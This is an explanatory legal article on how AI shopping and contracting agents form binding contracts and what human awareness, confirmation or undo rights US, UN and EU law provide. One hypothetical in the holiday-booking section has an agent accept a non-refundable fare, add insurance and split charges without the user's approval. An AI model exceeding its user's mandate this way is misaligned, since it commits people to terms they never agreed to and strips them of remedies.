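# Human awareness and review when AI agents make contracts

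## What does it mean for an AI agent to make a contract?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps and can act on other systems. For example, it can search a shop's catalogue, fill in a form, send a message or pay. When one of those steps is placing an order or clicking "I agree", the software takes part in automated contracting, which means forming or performing a contract through a system that can act without a person reviewing each action. Firms did this long before language models existed, using stock systems that reordered parts from a supplier's system. Those systems bought parts that somebody had listed, on terms that somebody had negotiated, whereas an AI agent can pick the product, the seller and the terms.

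AI agents so far account for only 0.4% of e-commerce transactions, according to an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company cited in Realtid's Swedish news report *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. But OpenAI and Google both added payment features to their consumer agents in November 2026, so what a person should know, approve or be able to undo when an agent makes a contract for them is now a practical question.

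The user is the person or firm for whom the agent contracts, and the counterparty is the other side, whether or not it also uses an agent. The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is normally a person with authority to bind someone else, and calling software an agent does not make it one. American statutes use a separate and much wider term, "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, defines it as an automated means of acting "without review or action by an individual". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this definition covers online subscription forms as well as AI systems.

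### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side can complete the agreement by saying yes. Acceptance is agreement to those terms without changes. A reply that changes the terms is generally a counter-offer, which the first side can accept or reject. Common-law countries also require consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something. Most everyday contracts don't need to be written down or signed.

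In an online shop, the product page is usually only an invitation to make an offer. The customer's order is the offer, and the merchant accepts by confirming it or sending the goods, depending on the merchant's terms. When an agent shops for a user, the contract therefore may not form at the moment the user approves the purchase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's caution that approving a payment does not necessarily place an order, and that users should look for the retailer's confirmation.

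Courts use an objective test to decide whether two sides agreed. They ask what a reasonable person in the counterparty's position would have understood from a party's words and conduct, and they disregard that party's private thoughts. The standard American example is Lucy v. Zehmer, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Zehmer used the back of a restaurant bill to write out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000, and later argued that he had been drinking and meant it as a joke. The court enforced the sale because Lucy had good reason to take him seriously.

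If an AI agent takes Zehmer's place, its order reaches the merchant with a name, a delivery address and a valid means of payment, and looks like any other order. The merchant cannot see whether the user wanted something different or never thought about the purchase. So the lack of human thought about a particular deal does not by itself prevent agreement, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as allowing a contract to bind even if nobody reviewed it. It is harder to determine whose action the order is, and without an answer the merchant has no buyer. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the rule that treats a system's action as a particular person's.

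The objective test protects a counterparty only if its reading of the situation was reasonable, so a seller who knew, or plainly should have known, that an order was a mistake is in a much weaker position. Assent can also be harder to prove. According to a commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the evidence of assent is thinner and easier to contest when an agent accepts terms under general instructions. Courts look at conduct, and there is less of the user's own conduct to examine when an agent acts for them.

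### Three degrees of delegation

The user's part in making a contract depends on how much they delegate to the agent. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) separates assisted buying, semi-agentic buying and autonomous agents, and a similar division works for contracts generally. In assisted buying, the agent recommends and the user buys. In semi-agentic buying, the agent buys when conditions the user set in advance are met. With an autonomous agent, the user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, including which terms to accept. Products move between these categories quickly, so it is worth checking where each one fits as of late 2026.

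ChatGPT's shopping search belongs to the first degree, though OpenAI tried to take it further. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from merchants such as Etsy without leaving the chat. Six months later it returned to product discovery, saying that the feature lacked the flexibility it wanted, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) says the feature failed because people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. A Walmart executive said that items sold inside the chatbot converted at a third of the rate of items that sent shoppers to Walmart's site. On November 11, 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) still described discovery as the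 centre of ChatGPT's business tools. Legal commentary that treats Instant Checkout as a live product is therefore out of date.

Two days after that report, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which is at the edge of the first degree because the agent does all the work but a person still approves each specific deal. The agent finds the goods and goes to the checkout, where the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the payment method, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Only US subscribers to the Pro plan can use it so far. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI plans to let users set rules on spending, product categories and time periods. Those rules would move the product into the second degree.

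Amazon's shopping assistant can already buy products for users. Jagran's *AI शॉपिंग एजेंट्स की एंट्री*, a Hindi-language report from November 2026, describes an auto-buy feature that lets the user name a price or a discount. When the product reaches it, the assistant places the order and charges a saved card. The instruction stays active for six months. Teknófilo's *¿Darías a una IA tu tarjeta de crédito?* describes the US service in the same way. Jagran adds that in India the assistant can track prices and fill the cart but the user has to pay, so how much the assistant does on its own depends on the country.

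A product's name is a poor guide to whether it buys without asking. Google's price-triggered feature, Agentic checkout, sounds like Amazon's, but Google promised in its launch post, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, to ask permission before every purchase, so the trigger only sends the user a request.

The best candidate for the third degree is Tasks in Gemini, which Google made free in six countries on November 17, 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). The user describes an errand, and Gemini searches, compares and goes through the checkout. In the US it can also pay, within a spending limit. It is not entirely clear whether Gemini can conclude the purchase alone. Jagran reports that users can choose to have Gemini ask for approval before it pays, which implies that they can also choose not to. RBC-Ukraine, in *Gemini вышел за пределы чата*, reports that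 Gemini always asks before it presses "Buy". Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, writes that the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user, which fits either account. If RBC-Ukraine is right, Gemini has a third-degree agent's freedom to choose what to buy but only a first-degree agent's role in making the contract.

Walmart's Agent Profiles are a clearer example of an agent spending without new approval for each purchase. According to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, a Polish trade report on the October announcement, customers approve every purchase by default but can instead let an agent spend up to a limit. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples, and kept the right to ask for extra approval even below the limit. In mid-November, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) described the caps as already available to customers.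 An agent shopping at Walmart has little influence over terms, because the goods it chooses come with Walmart's conditions. Consumer agents mostly "choose terms" this way at present, by choosing between offers with fixed terms. Bargaining over price or quantity is more plausible between businesses.

### Four kinds of oversight

Keeping "a human in the loop" can mean at least four different things, which people often treat as one. Awareness is knowing that a contract is about to form or has formed, and knowing its main terms. Review means that a person examines a proposed or completed contract and has the power to change or stop it. Confirmation is a step the user must take before the agent can conclude the contract. The power to undo is the ability to get out of the contract afterwards.

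Any of these can exist without the others. For example, someone who scans a fingerprint without reading the screen has confirmed the contract but not reviewed it. If a person reads a receipt for goods they cannot return, they are only aware of the contract.

The user can first exercise control when giving the mandate, the recorded permission that sets out what the agent may agree to and within what limits. At this point the user knows their own instructions but cannot know the deal, because no deal exists yet. A mandate can include details such as those on Google Wallet's new Agents page, for example, which shows the item, budget, expiry date, delivery address and permitted shops for each open task, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*. To change a task, the user has to cancel it and create a new one.

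The agent should ask the user to confirm just before it makes the contract, when it has found an actual offer and the user can look at its terms. If the user does nothing, the agent does not make the contract.

An objection window reverses that default. The agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user stops it. For example, it might announce at noon that it will book a certain flight at two o'clock. A user who sleeps through those two hours is committed to a contract, which a confirmation rule would have prevented. Amazon's six-month price instruction differs from both. The user can presumably cancel it at any time, but unless a warning arrives before the order goes through, they never know that a purchase is imminent while they can still prevent it.

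Reviewing a contract after an agent has made it can still uncover an error, but fixing the error then requires someone's cooperation or a legal right. Google Wallet's Agents page lets users "view and monitor" what Gemini has bought (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*). The page does not give refunds, so users must seek them from the seller or the bank, according to TecnoAndroid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments by agents, creates evidence of what information each participant had, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that this does not help someone whose agent bought something they never approved.

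### A holiday for under $3,000

In an example from the payments news site PYMNTS, a user tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent picks the airline, accepts a non-refundable fare, adds travel insurance and splits the cost across several charges, all without asking again. Suppose the total comes to $2,900 and the user gave no other instructions.

| Choice | Did the user know of it beforehand? | Did the user approve it? |
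|---|---|---|
| Total under $3,000 | Yes | Yes, in the mandate |
| The airline | No | Only in the sense that the trip needed one |
| A non-refundable fare | No | No |
| Travel insurance | No | No, and the request did not mention it |
| Several charges | No | No |

The agent kept to the only limit it had, but the user approved only one of the five lines in the table. Of the other four, the agent's choice of airline is the easiest to defend, since nobody can book a flight without choosing a carrier. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta and United bar purchases by AI agents. An agent that respects the ban therefore leaves two large airlines out of its comparison, and the user may not know this.

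The fare is more serious, because by accepting it the agent also gave up most of the user's power to undo the purchase. The insurance is a separate contract, probably with a separate company. A holiday is a bundle of contracts, each with its own offer and acceptance, and permission for one does not obviously extend to the next. For this reason, the Mondaq commentary distinguishes authority to spend from authority to accept terms, or to renew or substitute. This user granted authority to spend and never mentioned the rest.

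Whether the user must pay is a separate question from what the user approved, and it depends largely on whether the law attributes the agent's order to the user. Under the objective test, the airline received an ordinary order and had no reason to doubt it.

Whether a confirmation screen would have helped depends on what it displayed. If it listed only the merchant, items, total and card, the user might have seen $2,900 and an airline's name, and could have approved the budget a second time without learning whether the fare was refundable. Adding "refundable fares only" to the original request would have helped more than such a screen.

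### What each stop costs

Each time an agent stops for human review, a person has a chance to catch an error. The review also takes time and attention, and the offer may expire while the agent waits.

The expected savings from asking the user to confirm a booking can be close to the expected cost. Suppose one booking in twenty contains an error that costs the user $400, and a user who checks catches half of these errors. Asking then saves an average of $10 per booking. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the fare rises by $150 while the agent waits for an answer, asking costs an average of $15 plus the user's time, so it is better to let the agent book. But if the error would waste a non-refundable fare of $1,200, asking saves an average of $30 and is worthwhile. So no rule that always or never requires confirmation will be right for every contract.

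Adding a stop can also weaken the others, because users pay less attention when they have to approve too many requests. This is called approval fatigue. In the holiday example, a user who had to approve all five choices might read the first request carefully and approve the fifth without reading it.

Most people say they would still rather review a purchase before an AI agent completes it. In a survey by the identity company Okta, reported by Digiday, 67% of consumers were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase before reviewing it themselves and 31% were likely to, although 62% of early adopters would allow it. These answers concern a hypothetical purchase, so they don't show how carefully the same people would read a real review screen.

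## Is a contract binding if no person reviewed it?

A contract is usually binding even if no person reviewed it. Almost every American state has a statute that allows two computers to form a contract without human review, and a 2024 United Nations model law includes the same rule for AI systems. Neither text makes every such contract valid. Ordinary contract law still determines what the user agreed to, and legal scholars disagree about how well it works when software has chosen the terms.

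### The American rule

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" by the absence of human review, so the term covers simple software as well as AI agents. One of the drafters' examples was an online bookshop whose website takes and confirms orders.

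The Act also uses the term "automated transaction" for a deal in which no individual ordinarily reviews the acts or records of at least one side. If a ChatGPT Wallet user approves a purchase with a fingerprint and the shop's system accepts the order without human review, the sale is still an automated transaction.

Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button and has reason to know that the click will complete the sale. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* is one state's version and uses the uniform wording.

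The drafters wrote in their official comments that when no person reviews a contract, the intention to make it comes from programming and using the machine. They had in mind a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier when stock figures fall within preset limits. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own limits, confirms it and processes the shipment. Nobody reads the order, but it carries out the choices people on both sides made when they set the limits.

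The carmaker's order also has to count as the carmaker's act. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The comments give three examples: a person who types their name on an emailed purchase order, an authorized employee who types that person's name, and a computer that issues the order when stock runs low. The drafters would attribute all three orders to the person or firm behind them. They regard software as a tool without a will of its own, so its user is responsible for the results.

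However, the strongest statements of this position are in the comments and the preface, and legislatures enact only the text. Comments guide courts but don't bind them. The drafters also wrote in the preface that they were leaving attribution rules to other law. An American judge deciding whether an AI agent's order was the user's act therefore has clear advice from the drafters but fairly little guidance in the statute itself.

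Under Section 14, a contract "may be formed" by software. This removes an obstacle but doesn't guarantee a contract, and ordinary law determines the terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws described the Act as a way to remove barriers to electronic commerce and said it was not a general contracting statute. The Act leaves most contract law unchanged, though it gives individuals a special right to avoid the effects of some errors they make when dealing with someone else's software.

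### The federal counterpart

Congress passed a matching rule in 2000 as part of the E-SIGN Act, which is in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Under this rule, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

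The federal definition of an electronic agent in the U.S. Code is almost the same as the uniform one, but it adds the words "at the time of the action or response" to the requirement that the software act without review by an individual. These words make it clearer that giving the agent a mandate in advance does not count as review. A user who writes careful instructions on Monday has not reviewed the purchase the agent makes on Thursday, so the software is still an electronic agent when it makes that purchase.

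But Congress did not define "attributable". The federal rule protects a contract if the agent's act is legally the user's, and other law, mostly state law, determines whether it is. A state that adopts the uniform Act can also apply it instead of the federal rule, so the federal rule probably matters most in New York.

### The UN model law

UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a Guide to Enactment, which gives the reasons for each article. A 2005 UN convention on electronic communications already protected contracts formed by automated message systems, and it was in force in 18 countries when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law. The Model Law is meant to cover AI systems too, although UNCITRAL deliberately used the term "automated system" instead of "artificial intelligence".

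Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL included "necessary" so that a system still counts as automated even if somebody supervises it. The article covers deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic systems, whose output is uncertain in any one case but falls within a range of probabilities. The Guide also distinguishes systems that carry out predefined actions, like the carmaker's computer, from those that pursue a predefined objective, like an AI agent. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that the system has a will.

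Under Article 5, the counterpart of section 14, a contract does not lose its validity or enforceability "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The same rule protects individual steps in making or carrying out a contract, such as an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. UNCITRAL gave two reasons for the rule. First, some doubted that such contracts were valid, because it can be difficult to explain what an AI system did or to trace its output to anyone's will. Second, UNCITRAL wanted to avoid separate bodies of contract law for deals with and without a person involved.

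Article 7 covers attribution in more detail than the American text. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. For example, a trading platform's rules might treat every order from an account as the account holder's. Without such a procedure, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

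The Guide lists factors for finding that person:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefits
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- the usual practice in the trade or between the parties

When a consumer uses a shopping agent, the factors for deciding who is bound by the contract conflict. A company such as Google runs the system and controls much of its behaviour, but the user sets the task and gets the goods. UNCITRAL also wrote that operating a system as a service does not settle the question, so the user is more likely to be bound than the company. The user can be bound without knowing about the agent's individual steps, but keeps any claim they have against the company that supplied the agent.

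UNCITRAL also considered a rule on what a user intends or knows when software acts for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it to use, which is similar to the American comment on programming and use. UNCITRAL dropped the idea because legal systems have such different requirements, and left the matter to judges. The Model Law therefore has no rule for determining what a user intended, although its rule for attributing the software's actions to a person is fuller than the American Act's.

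Articles 9 and 10 of the Model Law preserve duties imposed by other laws. UNCITRAL considered requiring disclosure but decided against it, so the Model Law gives a seller no right to know that the buyer is an AI agent. Article 9 leaves in force any other law that requires such a notice. The Guide's examples of useful disclosures include who deployed the system, its operation logs and any malfunction, although the Guide acknowledges that a user may be unable to get this information from the company that runs the system. Under article 10, using software does not by itself excuse anyone from a legal duty. A firm whose agent leaves out a mandatory notice breaks the rule, just as it would if an employee had left the notice out. The Model Law also does not require human oversight, but it does not override laws that do.

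A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade to help its members take up UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Canada, however, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996. Anyone who wants to rely on the Model Law in a particular country should first check its status table, which UNCITRAL (2025) maintains.

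### What "on the sole ground" leaves open

The phrase rules out only the argument that a contract isn't binding because no person reviewed it. A simple way to apply it is to imagine that a person had reviewed the contract and ask whether anything is still wrong with it. The table applies this test to several complaints a user might make about an agent's booking or purchase.

| The user's complaint | Does article 5 block it? | Why |
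|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked at the booking | Yes | The lack of review is the only ground |
| A thief used my account | No | The order may not be the user's act |
| The seller knew the price was a slip | No | The law of mistake still applies |
| The law required a notice before I paid | No | Mandatory law takes priority |
| Our contract required a manager's approval | No | The parties chose to require a person |
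| The term is grossly unfair | No | Rules on unfair terms still apply |

The fifth row, a contractual requirement for human involvement, is UNCITRAL's own example of another ground. Two companies can agree that no order above $50,000 is binding until a named manager approves it. Without that approval, such an order breaks the agreement and is not binding, and article 5 does not change that.

The word "sole" also allows the lack of review to matter alongside another ground for challenging the contract. If a user argues that the contract rests on a mistake, the fact that nobody checked the order helps explain how the mistake happened, but it could also hurt the user's case. American courts tend to leave the risk of a mistake with a party who knew how little they knew and went ahead anyway, which fairly describes many people who use shopping agents.

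### Does a vague instruction count as assent?

Law professor Lauren Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) argues that vague instructions to an algorithm may not show assent to the result. The carmaker's limits on price and quantity are strong evidence of which orders it wants. Suppose instead that an office manager tells an agent to "get us a better deal on cleaning", and the agent signs a three-year contract that renews automatically. The instruction is good evidence that the firm wanted a cleaning contract, but poor evidence that it wanted one for three years and no evidence that it wanted automatic renewal.

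The usual reply is the objective test, under which courts judge agreement by how a party's conduct would look to a reasonable person in the other party's position. The cleaning company never saw the instruction, only an acceptance from the firm's account that a reasonable person would have taken seriously. People also often accept terms without reading them, and courts generally hold them to those terms. It is hard to see why the result should differ when a person has software click "I agree" for them.

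This reply is incomplete, though, because the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed in its comment on click-through agreements that the person had been able to see the conditions before clicking. A customer who ignores a link to the terms has had that chance, but the office manager may never have visited the page. The agent had the chance to see the terms, but section 14 does not specify whether that counts as the manager having had it.

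Scholz's objection therefore seems stronger against particular terms than against the existence of the contract. It is also stronger if the cleaning company knew it was dealing with a loosely instructed agent, because the company then has less reason to assume that a person chose the renewal clause. On this view, a person could supply the missing assent by reviewing a confirmation screen that showed the three-year term, or by giving the agent a mandate that allowed contracts of up to three years. The cleaning company also has reason to want one or the other, since it would have to prove assent in a dispute.

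### Contracts that people keep for themselves

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a Spanish professor of commercial law, thinks the law should recognise automated contracts, but she doubts that extending the rules on electronic contracts can achieve this. In *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2025), she describes electronic contracting as a problem of form. A person still made the decision but sent it by email instead of by letter, so the law only had to treat the two as equivalent. With an AI system, no person makes the decision, so the law has no earlier human act to treat as its equivalent.

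Her point matters particularly in the EU. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts and forbids them to deny a contract validity because it is electronic. Spain's version gives electronic contracts full effect when consent and the other requirements for validity are present. Neither rule settles whether consent is present when an agent chose the deal, whereas the American Act directly addresses the absence of a person.

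Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also proposes a category of "intuitu homini" contracts, in which the parties limit the use of automated systems. The name echoes an older legal term, "intuitu personae", for contracts that depend on who the other party is, such as a commission for a portrait. In an intuitu homini contract, it matters that the other party is human, or at least that a human decides. Because the parties set the limit, the idea is narrower than a legal ban on automated contracts of a certain kind. It also fits the Model Law, under which parties are free to keep automated systems out of their dealings.

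Delta's and United's bans on purchases by AI agents show that businesses already want such limits. These contracts would make human review a condition of the deal, and the parties would need to define it carefully. If a clause requires "a decision by a natural person", it is unclear whether a manager satisfies it by pressing a button next to an agent's recommendation. A clause that specifies who must approve the deal, and what they must have in front of them, would be much easier to enforce. But the parties would lose most of the speed that agents offer, so such a clause makes more sense for a merger or a long lease than for a routine order of printer paper.

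### Is the software a tool or an agent?

Deborah DeMott, who was the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, argues that an AI agent is not an agent in law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews her argument and mostly agrees. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes loyalty to the principal, works under the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software has no legal personality and cannot owe or pay anything. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and thinks its complexity makes no legal difference.

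If she is right, review doesn't affect whether the user has a contract, because people are responsible for what their tools do, whether or not they watch them. Users would review the agent's choices to protect themselves, as they might check a spreadsheet before sending it to a client.

Users might still be bound by a contract that exceeded their instructions if the law treated the software as a legal agent. A human agent who exceeds their instructions does not always bind the principal, but under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal answers for an agent who reasonably appears to have permission because of something the principal said or did. DeMott thinks this doctrine could be useful for AI agents even though they are tools. It would stop a user from escaping a contract by relying on instructions that the shop could not see. Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant, since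 the user of a tool is responsible anyway. She also doubts that it fits, because apparent authority requires the other side to perceive two entities, and a customer who deals with a company's bot may see only the company. In Moffatt v Air Canada, a dispute over what an airline's chatbot had told a customer, a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website.

For an ordinary purchase from an innocent shop, the tool view and the agency view usually give the same result. They differ on knowledge, because agency law treats a principal as knowing the material facts that the agent knows. If courts applied this rule to software, an office manager whose agent had processed forty pages of terms would count as knowing about the renewal clause on page thirty-one, even if the manager was unaware of it. This would close the gap in the click-through argument, to the user's disadvantage.

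DeMott sees some advantages in this rule because it would simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is wary because the doctrine was made for human knowledge, and it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows". This is most difficult for information the model absorbed in training. A court could more easily apply the rule to terms that an agent opened during a purchase, since those might appear in its logs. The rule would still be harsh on consumers, who use agents partly to avoid reading such terms.

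### From reordering parts to choosing terms

The older rules were made for systems like the carmaker's. The American Act's drafters wrote that they assumed software would stay within its programming, but they also foresaw programs that could learn and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to take such developments into account when interpreting the definition of an electronic agent. UNCITRAL had AI systems in mind from the start. On the narrow question of whether software can form a contract without human review, both texts apply to AI agents with little difficulty.

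The American account of intention applies less well to consumers' AI agents. It finds intention in both programming and using a system, and the carmaker did both. A consumer only uses the agent, which a technology company built and trained, so the consumer's intention has to come entirely from the instruction and the decision to start the agent. The instruction "Buy these headphones if they drop below $200" covers almost everything in the resulting sale, while the instruction about cleaning covers very little.

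Firms that used older automated contracting, like the carmaker and its supplier, would often also have signed a framework agreement about how their computers would trade. Such an agreement can settle attribution, liability and disclosure before the first order. UNCITRAL found that firms were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and under such agreements. When an AI agent visits an unfamiliar shop, the only framework is whatever terms the shop puts on its website.

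An office manager who wants to get out of the three-year cleaning contract should therefore expect the argument that nobody reviewed it to fail. The argument that the firm never agreed to three years is better, but it depends on ordinary contract law, and the cleaning company can answer that it relied on an acceptance that looked normal.

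## When does the law still require a person to see or confirm the terms?

Neither American nor EU law has a general rule that a person must read a contract before an AI agent makes it. EU consumer law comes closest. An online shop must show a consumer the main terms directly before the order, and the consumer can get out of the contract if the order button did not make the duty to pay clear. The main American rule only helps people undo some input errors. Legislators wrote almost all of these rules for a person at a screen, so it is often unclear whether a shop has complied when only software read the page.

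### The American rule on input errors

Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. West Virginia's version is *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*. Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 1 on a website, and the site takes the order without showing a page for checking it. The shopper can get out of the order even though the mistake was their own.

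Once the shopper learns of the error, they must promptly tell the shop that they did not intend the order, and take reasonable steps to return the goods. They must not have used the goods or benefited from them, which rules out some purchases altogether. For example, someone who buys the wrong market report can delete the file, but the drafters counted access to the information as a benefit. The shop cannot exclude the right in its terms.

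Section 10(2) doesn't require a shop to show a confirmation screen, but it gives the shop a good reason to. Once a shopper has had a chance to correct the order, the special right ends and the ordinary law of mistake applies, even if the shopper clicked past the screen without reading it.

### When the user's own agent makes the mistake

The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10(2) more broadly, as letting individuals avoid a purchase by an AI agent if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, whether or not the error was theirs. Stern and Greenwood take a similar view in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, using the example of a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. If this reading is right, a provider whose agent buys without a review step leaves its customers' purchases open to reversal in almost every state.

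The wording offers little support for this reading. The provision covers an error "made by the individual", and the drafters explained in their comments that an error by the software is a system error, which the provision does not cover. The individual must also have been dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". Since the drafters treated software as its user's tool, a shopping agent would count as the user's own electronic agent.

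The table applies the wording to four versions of the mug order. In each one, nobody offered the shopper a chance to correct it.

| What happened | Does section 10(2) apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper typed 100 on the seller's website | Yes | A person made the error with the seller's software |
| The shopper typed 100 into the seller's own AI assistant | Probably | The assistant is also the seller's software |
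| The shopper typed 100 into an independent agent, which ordered 100 | Doubtful | The agent is not the seller's |
| The shopper asked for 1 and the agent ordered 100 | No | The software made the error |

The third case supports the broad reading best, because a person made the error and a technology company runs the agent. But section 10 covers errors in a transmission between the parties to a transaction, and the technology company is not a party to the sale of mugs. The seller received an order for 100, exactly as the agent sent it. Letting the shopper cancel would make the seller bear the loss from a missing safeguard in a product it did not design and could not inspect.

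The second case could matter more in practice, because large retailers run shopping agents themselves. If a user of Amazon's auto-buy feature enters a target price of $500 instead of $50 and Amazon is the seller, the user has made an error in dealing with the seller's software. The right then depends on whether Amazon gave the user a chance to check the figure.

Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the effects of these provisions are "largely untested". They also ask whether any agent's purchase would be final before its user had time to review it, and how much time would be reasonable. The narrow reading avoids that problem but gives users no special protection from their own agents.

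Providers have reasons to add a review step even if the narrow reading is correct. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, partly because of section 10(2). A prompt also helps the provider in a dispute. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably ratified the purchase, or accepted it as their own.

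For businesses, section 10(1) is more promising. It applies when two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. If the procedure would have caught the error, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of the error. The drafters wrote that this covers machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree that each will hold any order over 500 units for a manual check. The buyer's agent sends an order for 1,000 units instead of 100, and the supplier ships it without checking. The buyer can rely on section 10(1) only if it made its own check rather than letting its agent skip it.

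### What an EU shop must show before an order

Under the Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, EUR-Lex, 2011), a trader must give a consumer some twenty items of information, or make them available, before an online contract binds the consumer. These items include the trader's identity, the total price, the right to withdraw and, since a 2019 amendment, whether automated decision-making personalised the price.

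Directly before the order, the trader must also make the consumer aware of the most important terms "in a clear and prominent manner". These are:

- the main characteristics of the goods or services
- the total price
- the duration of the contract, or how to end it if it is open-ended or renews automatically
- any minimum period for the consumer's obligations

A person hiring a cleaner for their own home would therefore have the right to see a three-year term just before ordering. The office manager whose agent signed a three-year cleaning contract would not have that right, because the manager was buying for a firm.

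The consequences of a breach depend on what the trader left out. A consumer does not have to pay additional charges that the trader failed to disclose. If the trader says nothing about the right of withdrawal, the consumer can have 12 more months to use it. The trader has to prove that it gave the information.

A shop only has to make the information on the long list available, so it probably complies if the user could have opened the page, even though only the agent did. The duty to make "the consumer aware" of the main terms is harder to meet this way. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report by an independent law-reform body, argues that information duties should stay the same however much an agent can find out for itself. It assumes that the consumer would receive the trader's information at the same time as the agent,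 perhaps in a notice that a contract is about to form, which doesn't happen when only the agent loads the checkout page.

A provider's own approval screen could fill the gap if it showed the required information. A screen like ChatGPT Wallet's would show nearly enough for buying a kettle, but for a subscription it would also need to show the duration and minimum term.

### The order button

Article 8(2) of the Directive also requires the trader to ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" the duty to pay when ordering. If there is a button, it must be labelled only with the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is. A trader that breaks the rule cannot hold the consumer to the order.

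The law has not settled whether an AI agent's click can count as the consumer's acknowledgement. On a strict reading it can't, because the rule exists so that a human notices the duty to pay. But a shop often cannot tell who is clicking, and a strict reading would also let a consumer order through an agent and then disown the order if the price fell. The European Law Institute treats an agent's actions as those of the consumer who deployed it. On that approach, an agent's click on a properly labelled button would bind the user, since the shop has met its obligation. This seems more workable, though possibly no human will see the warning.

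The shop is in a weaker position if the agent orders through a direct connection between two computer systems, because there may be no button. The shop still has a general duty to get an explicit acknowledgement. A field in the order data that means "I accept the duty to pay" might satisfy a court, but a cautious shop would ask the user to confirm personally.

For price-triggered purchases, the button may belong on the set-up screen. In Conny (2024), the Court of Justice considered a firm that helped tenants recover excess rent and charged a fee only if it succeeded. The court held that the button rule applies even when the duty to pay depends on a later event. If a shop lets a user click once to buy a product whenever its price falls below €200, that click arguably creates a similar conditional duty to pay, so its button would need the warning.

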